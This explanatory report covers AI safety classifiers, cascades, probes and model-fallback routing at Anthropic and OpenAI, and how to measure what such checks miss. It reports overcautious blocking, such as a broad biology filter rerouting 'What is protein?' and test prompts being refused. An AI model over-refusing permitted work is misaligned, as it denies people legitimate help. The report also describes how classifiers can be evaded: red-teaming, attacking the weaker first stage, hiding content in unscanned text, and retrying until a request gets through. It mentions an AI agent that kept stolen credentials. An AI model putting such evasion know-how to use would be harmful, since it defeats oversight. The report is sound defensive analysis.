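A cascade saves compute by running a light check on every case and a heavier check only on the cases the first one flags. If the first check uses c₁ units of compute per case, the second uses c₂, and the first flags a share p of cases, the average per case is c₁ + p × c₂. For example, if the first check uses 5 units, the second uses 100, and the first flags 5% of cases, the average is 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 units, a tenth of the compute needed to run the heavier check on every case.

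In the 40-exchange example, a first stage that uses little compute could read each new exchange, and a second stage could read the whole history whenever the first finds something suspicious. If that happens at random on 5% of turns, the second stage reads 61,500 tokens on average instead of 1,230,000. That is about as many as a check of only the newest exchange would read, so a whole-conversation check is practical even without a cache.

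Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless conversations and the second stage flags 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%.

Missed cases are a bigger problem, because the second stage never reads conversations that the first stage misses. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful conversations to the second, which catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would only raise this to 95%.

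This limit matters most when harm depends on the connection between distant messages. If the first stage reads only the newest exchange, it will probably pass the question in exchange 35 about the photograph. The second stage could connect that question to the remark about the former partner in exchange 12, but it doesn't run if the first stage passes the question.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several first stages with the same second stage, a classifier built from the largest model. The two best were a probe and a version of the main model with only its last layer retrained for classification. Each reduced computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. In some settings the two stages together were slightly more accurate than the second alone, because the first had already removed harmless cases that the second would have flagged by mistake.

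The researchers warn that this result may not hold against people trying to avoid detection, because they would need to get past only the weaker check. They didn't test any of the classifiers against people targeting them directly.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has tested a cascade against such people. Cunningham and colleagues started from the company's previous system, which checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's reply with a smaller one. This system missed harm that could be recognized only by reading the prompt and reply together, including replies whose meaning depended on the prompt.

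The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed no special training, because they took the kind of classifier they had been using for prompts and let it continue reading into the reply. This raised the cost of the checks by 50%, because a model the size of Claude Haiku now read the replies instead of the smaller one.

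To test each system, Anthropic paid people to look for ways around it, a practice called red-teaming. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

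| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals, share of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

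The compute column compares the checks with each other, not with the main model. The final system's 3.5 means it needs 3.5% of the computation of the previous checks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The exchange classifier reduced the rate of vulnerabilities by slightly more than half, but this figure is based on only two vulnerabilities found in that system. If the two systems had been equally easy to get around, the chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier would still have been about one in four. The same calculation for the final system and the previous one gives about one in seven. Both results suggest an improvement, but neither is strong evidence on its own.

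Other red-teaming results are further evidence of the improvement. Participants found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the previous system, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the cascade, although experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody found such a method against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

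The tests weren't identical, though. For the last two systems, Anthropic offered a higher maximum reward, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes were meant to make the red-teaming more effective, so they probably don't explain why participants found fewer vulnerabilities.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. But the researchers' own version of the original system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop in their direct comparison is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the cascade did.

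### Where the savings came from

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third as much compute, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the formula gives an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, which matches the researchers' figure. Reducing the second stage's compute would save little, so the operator would need a first stage that uses less compute to lower the total much further.

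The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier alone used three times less compute than the old one. That leaves a saving of about 1.8 times from the cascade itself, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts.

The final system replaced the first classifier with a probe. At each token, the main model computes thousands of numbers in every layer. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds the results into a score. For the public model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

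Training the probe was difficult because each exchange had only one label. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and a simple training method would have penalised the probe for scoring that text as harmless. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, which kept a single unusual word from triggering a flag.

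How a probe combines its scores also determines how well it handles long inputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe based on the average of all tokens performed worse than even their smallest classifier, and they attribute its weakness on long inputs to dilution. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average did much better. This second probe works somewhat like a sliding scan with very short windows, except that the main model has already processed each token in the context of the earlier conversation.

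The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it would be a poor choice for blocking answers on its own. As a first stage, it sent about 5.5% of production traffic to a second classifier. For those cases, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. The probe and the second classifier make different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers do, so the combined score is more accurate than either score alone.

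Because the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is close to p × c₂. The updated second-stage classifier uses about 50 on the table's scale, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not far from the reported 3.5. Almost all the compute now goes to the second stage, whereas most of it went to the first stage in the earlier cascade. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

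A probe could also help with the photograph in exchange 35, because the main model processes that question with the remark from exchange 12 in its context. But the probe might not respond to the connection between the two. The researchers trained it to detect weapons-related content, and for their detailed analysis of the probe they cut the test conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, a third of the example's length.

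### Who bears the cost

Users have to put up with both the delay and the mistaken flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce false alarms on Claude Fable 5 but doesn't intend to give up its cautious approach.

A flag can slow the next answer even if the product doesn't refuse. When a check moves a conversation to a fallback model, that model can't use the original model's cache. Anthropic's *prompt caching* lists an automatic fallback in Claude Code, its programming tool, among the model switches that start a fresh cache. At exchange 40, the fallback model has to process the whole 60,000-token history before it can answer, while the original model would have processed only the new message.

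The operator pays for the computation. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, nine of the 23 models cost at most $0.50 per thousand checks, and eight of those also met the three-second limit. The researchers used the results to choose models for their own product. At $0.50 per thousand checks, checking all 40 exchanges of a conversation would cost two cents, or $20,000 for a million conversations. A check that rereads a long history would cost more, because each request would contain far more text.

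Reviewers' time can be more expensive than either. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a check with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced about 1,090 flags. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 91 hours. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 mistaken flags, which take more than 800 hours to review.

Five minutes may be far too little to review a long conversation. At 250 words a minute and roughly one word per token, 60,000 tokens take about four hours to read. A sliding scan can direct the reviewer to a 4,096-token window, which takes about 16 minutes. If a whole-conversation check returns only a score, the reviewer has to search for the problem, so the operator saves reviewers' time by having the check also list the messages that led to its verdict.

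## Which part of the conversation should decide the routing

After a check flags a conversation, the product must choose a model for the newest message, which may have nothing to do with the flag. Suppose the check flagged a passage in exchange 12, and the user asks for a lasagne recipe in exchange 40. The operator has to decide whether exchange 12 should still affect which model answers.

The deciding text is the text that affects which model answers, and it can differ from the scanned text. A check may scan all 60,000 tokens of a conversation while the product acts only on a verdict about the newest message, as with the latest-message checks that take earlier text as context. A check may also scan only the newest message each time, but if the product keeps using the fallback model after a flag, a flag on exchange 12 still determines which model answers exchange 40.

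### Two kinds of routing error

Suppose a router scans a recent window of four exchanges and uses the fallback model whenever the check flags it. The window can be flagged or clean, and the final message can be harmful or harmless, so there are four cases.

| Window | Final message | Example | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Harmful | A user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank, then for a copy of the bank's login page. | Fallback |
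| Flagged | Harmless | A student asks how nerve toxins work, then asks for a shorter essay title. | Fallback |
| Clean | Harmless | A user plans a holiday, then asks about train times. | Main model |
| Clean | Harmful | A user asks which town a photograph shows, 23 exchanges after mentioning a former partner who won't share a new address. | Main model |

The router handles the bank and holiday conversations correctly. It sends the student's harmless question to a weaker model because of old text. It also lets the photograph question through, because the remark that makes it worrying is outside the window.

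Changing the window length reduces one error but increases the other. A router that scanned the whole conversation could connect the photograph to the former partner, but it would also keep scanning the student's question about toxins until the conversation ended. A shorter window would drop the student's question sooner but miss more connections.

In principle, a check that judges the newest message in light of the full history avoids both errors. A request for a shorter essay title is harmless whatever came before it, but whether the photograph question is harmless depends on the earlier messages. In practice, this judgement is difficult even for the models that write the answers. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a study in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. Most models were too willing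 to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. The study tested the models' answers, not a router, but the error is similar because the danger in the request came from what the user had already revealed.

### Three rules for carrying a flag forward

The simplest rule is to decide the routing separately for each message, so that a flag affects only the answer to the message that caused it. A second rule is to keep using the fallback for the rest of the conversation after a flag. A third is to carry forward a score that decreases over time.

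For the fading score, let s(t) be the check's score for exchange t alone, and r(t) the score that the router uses. The rule is

r(t) = the larger of s(t) and k × r(t−1),

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old scores fade. The router uses the fallback model whenever r(t) is at or above the threshold.

Suppose k is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, exchange 12 scores 0.9 and every other exchange scores close to 0. The router's score is 0.90 at exchange 12, then 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46 over the next three exchanges. The fallback model therefore answers exchanges 12, 13 and 14, and the main model returns at exchange 15.

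A high score lasts longer than a marginal one. With these settings, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.48 at the next exchange and has no lasting effect, while the maximum score of 1 keeps the fallback for three further exchanges. Raising k to 0.95 would make the original score of 0.9 last for eleven further exchanges. The other two rules are the extreme cases of the same formula. The router decides afresh at each exchange when k = 0, and one flag keeps the fallback until the conversation ends when k = 1, because the score never fades.

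A window of recent exchanges also gives the router a kind of memory, even if it makes each decision afresh. With a window of four exchanges, exchange 12 can trigger a flag at exchanges 12, 13, 14 and 15. At exchange 16 it leaves the window and no longer affects the decision, however high its score was. The table compares the options, assuming the window's score stays above the threshold while the window includes exchange 12.

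| Rule | Exchange 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest exchange, decided afresh | Fallback | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Fading score, k = 0.8 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Main | Main |
| Window of four exchanges, decided afresh | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Main |
| Fallback kept | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |

A check that scans the whole conversation rescans the flagged exchange every time and may flag it again. Deciding the routing afresh can then have the same result as keeping the fallback.

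The fading score doesn't record what the concern was about, so at exchange 13, the student's request for a title and a request for more detail about the toxin would both go to the fallback model. The score also doesn't help connect exchanges that are far apart. Even if the remark about the former partner had scored 0.9, its contribution would have fallen to about 0.005 by exchange 35.

Second, moderate scores don't accumulate, so a user could send a series of messages that each score 0.45 without reaching the threshold. The operator could add 80% of the old score to the new one instead of taking the larger, so that two such messages would reach 0.81. But then a harmless conversation in which every exchange scores 0.11 would cross the threshold at the eleventh exchange.

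### Claude's fallback

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model's responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, would answer instead in most cases. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) say the launch settings are deliberately conservative and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

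The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The false alarm probably happened because Anthropic had defined the biology category broadly, not because of old text in the conversation.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic started with a broad check because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

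In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology check should catch and retrained the check on them. In the company's own tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also verified that the new version still generally triggered on requests for harmful research and for dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it didn't give a detection rate.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four current triggers: offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. The fallback depends on both the subject and the model the user chose. Anthropic sets narrower limits on Opus 5 than on the more capable Opus 5.5.

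| Model chosen | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Advanced language model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Anthropic's own apps rerun the blocked request on the fallback model in the same conversation. They notify the user of the switch and label the response with the model that wrote it. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic originally planned to degrade Fable 5's answers about developing advanced language models and not tell users. After a public backlash, it replaced this plan within about a day with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

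After a switch, Anthropic by default keeps the less capable model selected for the rest of the conversation, although the user can switch back at any time. The switch back may not last, because the original request is still in the history and can trigger the same check again. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model.

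Editing is harder when the user doesn't know what caused the flag. The cause could be a search result or a file from much earlier in the conversation. Anthropic gives developers the policy area of a refusal and sometimes a short explanation, but no field identifies the passage that caused it.

Developers who use the Claude API have to set up fallbacks themselves. With Anthropic's server-side version, the API records which model answered after a refusal and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. The record contains the fallback model's name and a digital fingerprint of the conversation so far, and it lasts about an hour. The routing isn't guaranteed, so applications have to handle the API trying the original model again at any time.

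Anthropic says sticky routing is meant to avoid paying for an attempt that the check would predictably refuse again. Bricken and colleagues likewise advise developers not to resend a refused request to the same model. Retrying the main model at every message would often add delay and still end at the fallback.

When several AI agents work in one session, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model. The rest continue on Fable 5. A mistaken flag therefore affects only one agent's work, although that agent stays on the fallback model.

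### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI's routing began with a different concern, users in distress. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, for example those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found in tests that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

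Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test of the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces in full. Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation about "sensitive and emotional topics", that routing happens "on a per-message basis", and that any switch is temporary. This statement comes closer than the company's others to the rule of deciding afresh at each message.

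Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Claude's apps notify users of a switch automatically, so ChatGPT users were more likely to miss one. The heise online article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could change without the user noticing. The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered far more than the acute distress mentioned in OpenAI's first announcement.

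In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) began sending sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond more quickly, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) confirmed that the company had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The router covers more topics than this, and OpenAI doesn't publish the router's error rates. But when harm is this rare, most flags can easily be mistakes, as in the earlier example of a million conversations, which is a reason to make the switch temporary.

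A router that makes a new choice for each message can still take earlier messages into account. The model that answers also reads those messages, and OpenAI has trained its models to use them. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in tests of long conversations where the risk became clear over time, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so the percentages don't show how often the model still fails.

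OpenAI has also added safety summaries, short factual notes about worrying context from earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

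A written note avoids the fading score's first weakness because it records what the concern was about. For example, a note that a user wants to find a former partner would matter if the user asks about a photograph, but not if they ask for a lasagne recipe. So far, OpenAI has used this approach only for self-harm and harm to others, though it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

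### What the companies don't disclose

OpenAI says that its router uses "conversation context", but doesn't say how many messages or tokens that includes. "Per-message" describes only how often the router chooses a model. A router could choose per message whether it reads only the newest message or the whole conversation, but these two designs would handle the photograph question differently.

Anthropic is more specific and says its checks cover everything the model reads. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a cascade for Opus 5 that starts with a probe. A second model judges the input and output, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that model receives the full history at once, in windows or only in part.

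Neither company discloses how much weight its router gives to old text compared with the newest message, so an outsider can't work out how long one suspicious passage will affect a conversation, or how far apart two related messages can be before the router no longer links them.

### Whether a fallback should persist

The main argument for keeping the fallback is that it limits repeated attempts. If a check misses one harmful request in ten, and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries ten versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. If the routing is decided afresh each time, every version has a chance of reaching the more capable model. Keeping the fallback removes those repeated chances within the conversation.

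Switching back and forth also has drawbacks, because the new model starts without the old model's cache and possibly without its stored reasoning. For instance, Anthropic drops Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning when an Opus model takes over, because the Opus model can't read it.

The argument against persistence is that one mistake affects many harmless requests. According to VKTR, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. Suppose 5% of 40-exchange conversations get exactly one flag, which is equally likely at any exchange. A fallback that lasts for only one exchange answers 0.125% of all exchanges, while one that lasts for the rest of the conversation answers 2.6%, about 20 times as many. With the fading score from the earlier example, the figure is just under 0.4%.

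Routing disrupts some legitimate work much more than the average suggests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. OpenAI intended ChatGPT's fallback to be more careful, not less capable, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some users felt the company was treating adults like children.

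Keeping the fallback in place for the rest of the conversation is therefore easier to justify for weapons and cyberattacks, where a single success could do great harm and people may keep trying. There is less reason to do so in emotional conversations, where the switch is meant to give a careful answer to a particular message. But even for dangerous subjects, a fallback that ends with the conversation doesn't stop people from trying again in a new one.

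Account-wide measures can cover those attempts, but a single mistake can then affect all of a user's requests. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain access by joining a trusted-user programme, which could involve verifying their identity. The company acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases.

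Charging for refused requests is another way to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic bills some requests that its checks block before the model writes anything, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which include biology but not cybersecurity. An ordinary user may still pay for a mistaken refusal, but the charge doesn't make the next answer worse.

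For GPT-5.6, OpenAI keeps the extra checks in place rather than keeping the user on a fallback model. If an account sends many requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on all its requests to the Sol and Terra versions, whatever their subject. New risky activity extends the period, though OpenAI doesn't publish a formula or a fixed duration. While a check runs, the user can wait or retry with Luna, a faster but less capable version. A user flagged by mistake may wait longer, but can still get an answer from the model they selected.

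## What the unread part can hide, and how to measure it

A routing rule can't respond to harm that the check never detected. A check that reads only part of a conversation can miss harm because the text was outside its window, because the meaning depends on messages far apart, because a user's state changed slowly, or because the activity was split across several conversations. A longer window helps with only some of these, so an operator needs to know which ones occur in its traffic.

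### Text that arrives all at once

Suppose a provider receives a 60,000-token history in a single request, and the history contains a short harmful passage. If the passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the history, a window covering the most recent 6,000 tokens contains it about 10% of the time. The chance falls to 3% for a history of 200,000 tokens and 0.6% for a million.

These figures apply only to text that was not scanned when it arrived. In an ordinary chat, the same window covers every message when it is new. If 2% of conversations arrive all at once at this length, and harmful passages are spread evenly over all conversations, the window misses about 90% of the harmful passages in that 2%, or about 1.8% of all harmful passages.

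The loss could be larger in practice. Bulk histories are longer than most conversations, so they may contain a disproportionate number of harmful passages, and people trying to avoid a check have a reason to put harmful content in the parts it skips. An operator can at least measure how much text goes unread by logging how many new tokens each request contains and how many of those were scanned.

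### Meaning spread over distant turns

In the example of the former partner and the photograph, a check that runs on every message reads exchanges 12 and 35 separately, so it misses the connection between them.

A 40-exchange conversation contains 780 possible pairs of exchanges. A window of four exchanges that moves forward one exchange at a time covers both members of 114 pairs, or 15%. A window of ten covers 315 pairs, or 40%. Related messages are probably closer together than randomly chosen ones, so the windows should cover a larger share of related pairs. To know how much larger, an operator would have to measure the typical distance between related messages in its own traffic.

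Some evidence on what message-level moderation misses comes from chat between people rather than between a user and a language model. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games on Roblox, an online gaming platform with many underage users. They used text recognition to recover about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox masks words it considers unsafe before a message appears, so the recordings show what got past the filter. About 4% of the messages contained masked text.

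The researchers regrouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, because the same message can be harmless or unsafe depending on the messages around it. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled 5,208 of these conversations "absolutely unsafe". Human reviewers read 440 flagged examples from various categories of harm and confirmed 322, or 73%.

In one conversation, two users moved from wanting to see each other to sharing location details and proposing to meet that day. Roblox masked a message that followed a request for an address, but most of the conversation stayed visible. Kaushik and Hasan note that the steps weren't harmful individually but together pointed toward exploitation. Requests to continue on another app also tended to look like ordinary social talk unless a reader could see the surrounding messages.

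The 5,208 flags are not a reliable count of missed harm. On 2,000 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Kaushik and Hasan call their findings a lower bound because the model missed many unsafe conversations, but its mistaken flags inflate the count. If between 31% and 73% of the 5,208 flags were correct, about 1,600 to 3,800 of the flagged conversations were unsafe.

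Missing context explains only some of these failures. Profanity was the most common category among the flagged conversations, and a better filter could recognise much of it one message at a time. The researchers didn't run the same filter with and without the surrounding messages, so the study can't show how much harm the extra context would have revealed. They also had to infer how Roblox's filter works from its output.

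The researchers recommend judging whole conversations instead of single messages, but they warn that continuous monitoring could require too much computation for a platform with millions of users. They suggest reserving a slower, more capable check for users whose messages the filter has repeatedly masked, because a small number of users sent most of the masked messages. This is a cascade with the user's record as its first stage, so it would miss a user who never writes anything the filter masks, even if the conversation as a whole is worrying.

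### A slow change in the user

A user may become more distressed over several hours without any one message marking the change. The evidence is the difference between how the user writes now and how they wrote at the beginning, rather than a connection between two messages as in the photograph example. A window of recent messages doesn't include the beginning.

Suppose a check scores each exchange for distress from 0 to 1. The underlying level starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.01 per exchange, reaching 0.49 at exchange 40. Individual scores vary randomly around this level, typically by about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the check will probably never flag an exchange.

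In a window of four exchanges, the average of the last two should be 0.02 higher than the average of the first two, but random variation in that difference is about 0.1, which hides the rise. Across the whole conversation, the average of the last ten exchanges should be 0.30 higher than the average of the first ten, with random variation of only about 0.045, so the trend is obvious.

The check can find this trend without rereading 60,000 tokens by storing one score per exchange, or 40 numbers, and comparing recent scores with early ones. But it can detect only what the original scores measured, and a short story that becomes darker can also raise the scores. A rise is therefore a better reason to read the full conversation than to intervene.

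A check that reads only the latest message can catch the danger once the user states it plainly, but the product has lost the chance to respond earlier. A more serious failure is when the check misses the danger because the final request looks ordinary on its own, as some do in Transluce's simulated conversations.

### Activity divided between conversations

Even a check that reads the whole conversation can't detect an activity spread over several conversations if each one looks harmless. Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation, but this helps only when at least some of the conversations trigger a flag.

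Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for business customers partly to address this problem. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it isn't enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

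Looking for patterns over time requires stored conversations, which many businesses don't want a supplier to keep. In June, Anthropic announced that it would retain data from its most powerful models for 30 days, and customers objected. EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers hold the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. It entered public beta on 23 November 2026.

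Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities. They can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond what its user intended. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. These scans are offline and run in addition to Anthropic's real-time safeguards.

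When the monitoring finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. Abdullahi says it includes harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic gets an alert and some metadata, but its employees can't open the conversations.

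It is less clear how the customer's team reads the flagged conversations. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) cites documentation stating that the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. A customer that also keeps ordinary logs could presumably use the identifiers to find the conversations there. Without such logs, the team might know which transcript triggered a flag but be unable to judge whether the flag was correct.

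Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Anthropic may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years, even under zero-retention arrangements. It is also unclear how this general rule fits with EFS, in which the customer holds the data and Anthropic's staff can't review it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers have to staff the queue of alerts. This moves the work of handling false alarms from Anthropic to them. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor the news reports on the beta give a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system privately, but the customers quoted in the announcement mostly praise control over data, and their statements don't show that the monitoring finds misuse.

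According to Exame, the monitoring covers requests through Anthropic's main Messages interface but doesn't automatically extend to data held by other features, such as uploaded files. An operation that lasts longer than the rolling window could escape the monitoring, just as exchange 12 escapes a recent window. Because each customer holds its own records, it is uncertain whether the system could connect activity divided between two organisations.

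OpenAI has a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system checks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, but not the underlying text.

To judge either system, a customer would need to know how many known patterns of misuse it catches and how many false alerts a typical organisation gets each month. Companies that do legitimate security testing would be an important comparison group, because their normal work can look like an attack.

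### Planting a known passage

An operator can measure what its check misses by putting a known passage into harmless conversations. The passage should be one that the check reliably flags when it appears alone. Otherwise, a miss in a long conversation could mean that the check can't detect the passage at all.

A reasonable test might use conversations of 6,000, 15,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 120,000 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. It would use 200 conversations for each of the 25 combinations, for a total of 5,000. With 200 conversations, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

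The operator should run each conversation twice, once with the messages arriving one at a time and once with the whole history arriving together. A check that reads only the most recent 6,000 tokens should do well in the first run wherever the target passage is, but in the second it should catch only passages near the end. If it also misses early passages in the first run, the problem isn't that the history arrived all at once, and the operator should look for dilution, a processing error or messages that were never checked.

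The check also needs to run on each conversation without the passage, because the operator might otherwise count a mistaken flag as a detection. If the check flags 60% of long conversations with the passage and 15% of the same conversations without it, it may have found the passage in only about 45% of them. Recording which text triggered each flag gives a better estimate, if the check reports it.

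To test whether a check can connect distant messages, the operator can split the harmful meaning between two messages and place them 1, 3, 10, 20 and 35 exchanges apart. Each message should pass the check on its own. The operator should also test a harmless version of each pair. For example, if the first message mentions a former partner who won't share an address, the harmless version might instead mention a friend who has invited the user to visit, with the same question about the photograph. If the check flags both versions, it is responding to the question about the photograph rather than to the combination of messages.

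For a check with a window of four exchanges, detection should drop sharply between distances of 3 and 10. A whole-conversation check has no such limit, so if its detection rate also falls with distance, the guard is failing to use text in its input. This test would help fill the gap left by the short test conversations in published experiments.

The operator should measure the false-positive rate on real harmless conversations of the same length, because thresholds set on short synthetic conversations can fail badly on real ones. The operator should also count errors per conversation as well as per run of the check, because false alarms add up over repeated runs.

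Confirming a low error rate takes a large sample. If a check wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. An operator that wants this much precision for each of five conversation lengths needs 50,000 harmless conversations.

Planted passages are a poor test for gradual changes, because real distress develops in response to the conversation. Simulated users are more suitable. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic called for this kind of testing in a paper published on 13 November 2026. One AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

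The proposal is for testing the models that write answers, but an operator could use the same simulations to test a separate check. The operator could record the exchange at which the check first responds to growing distress and compare it with the exchange at which human experts think it should respond. To measure how often the check responds without cause, the operator could also run conversations that begin the same way but in which the distress doesn't grow.

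According to Kumari, Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide might score well, even though a person in distress may need an empathetic answer and directions to human support. A test for this kind of missed harm must therefore assess the response as well as the flag. Many operators would use another language model to grade the responses, but Anthropic notes that these graders can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers, so human experts need to check a sample of the grades.

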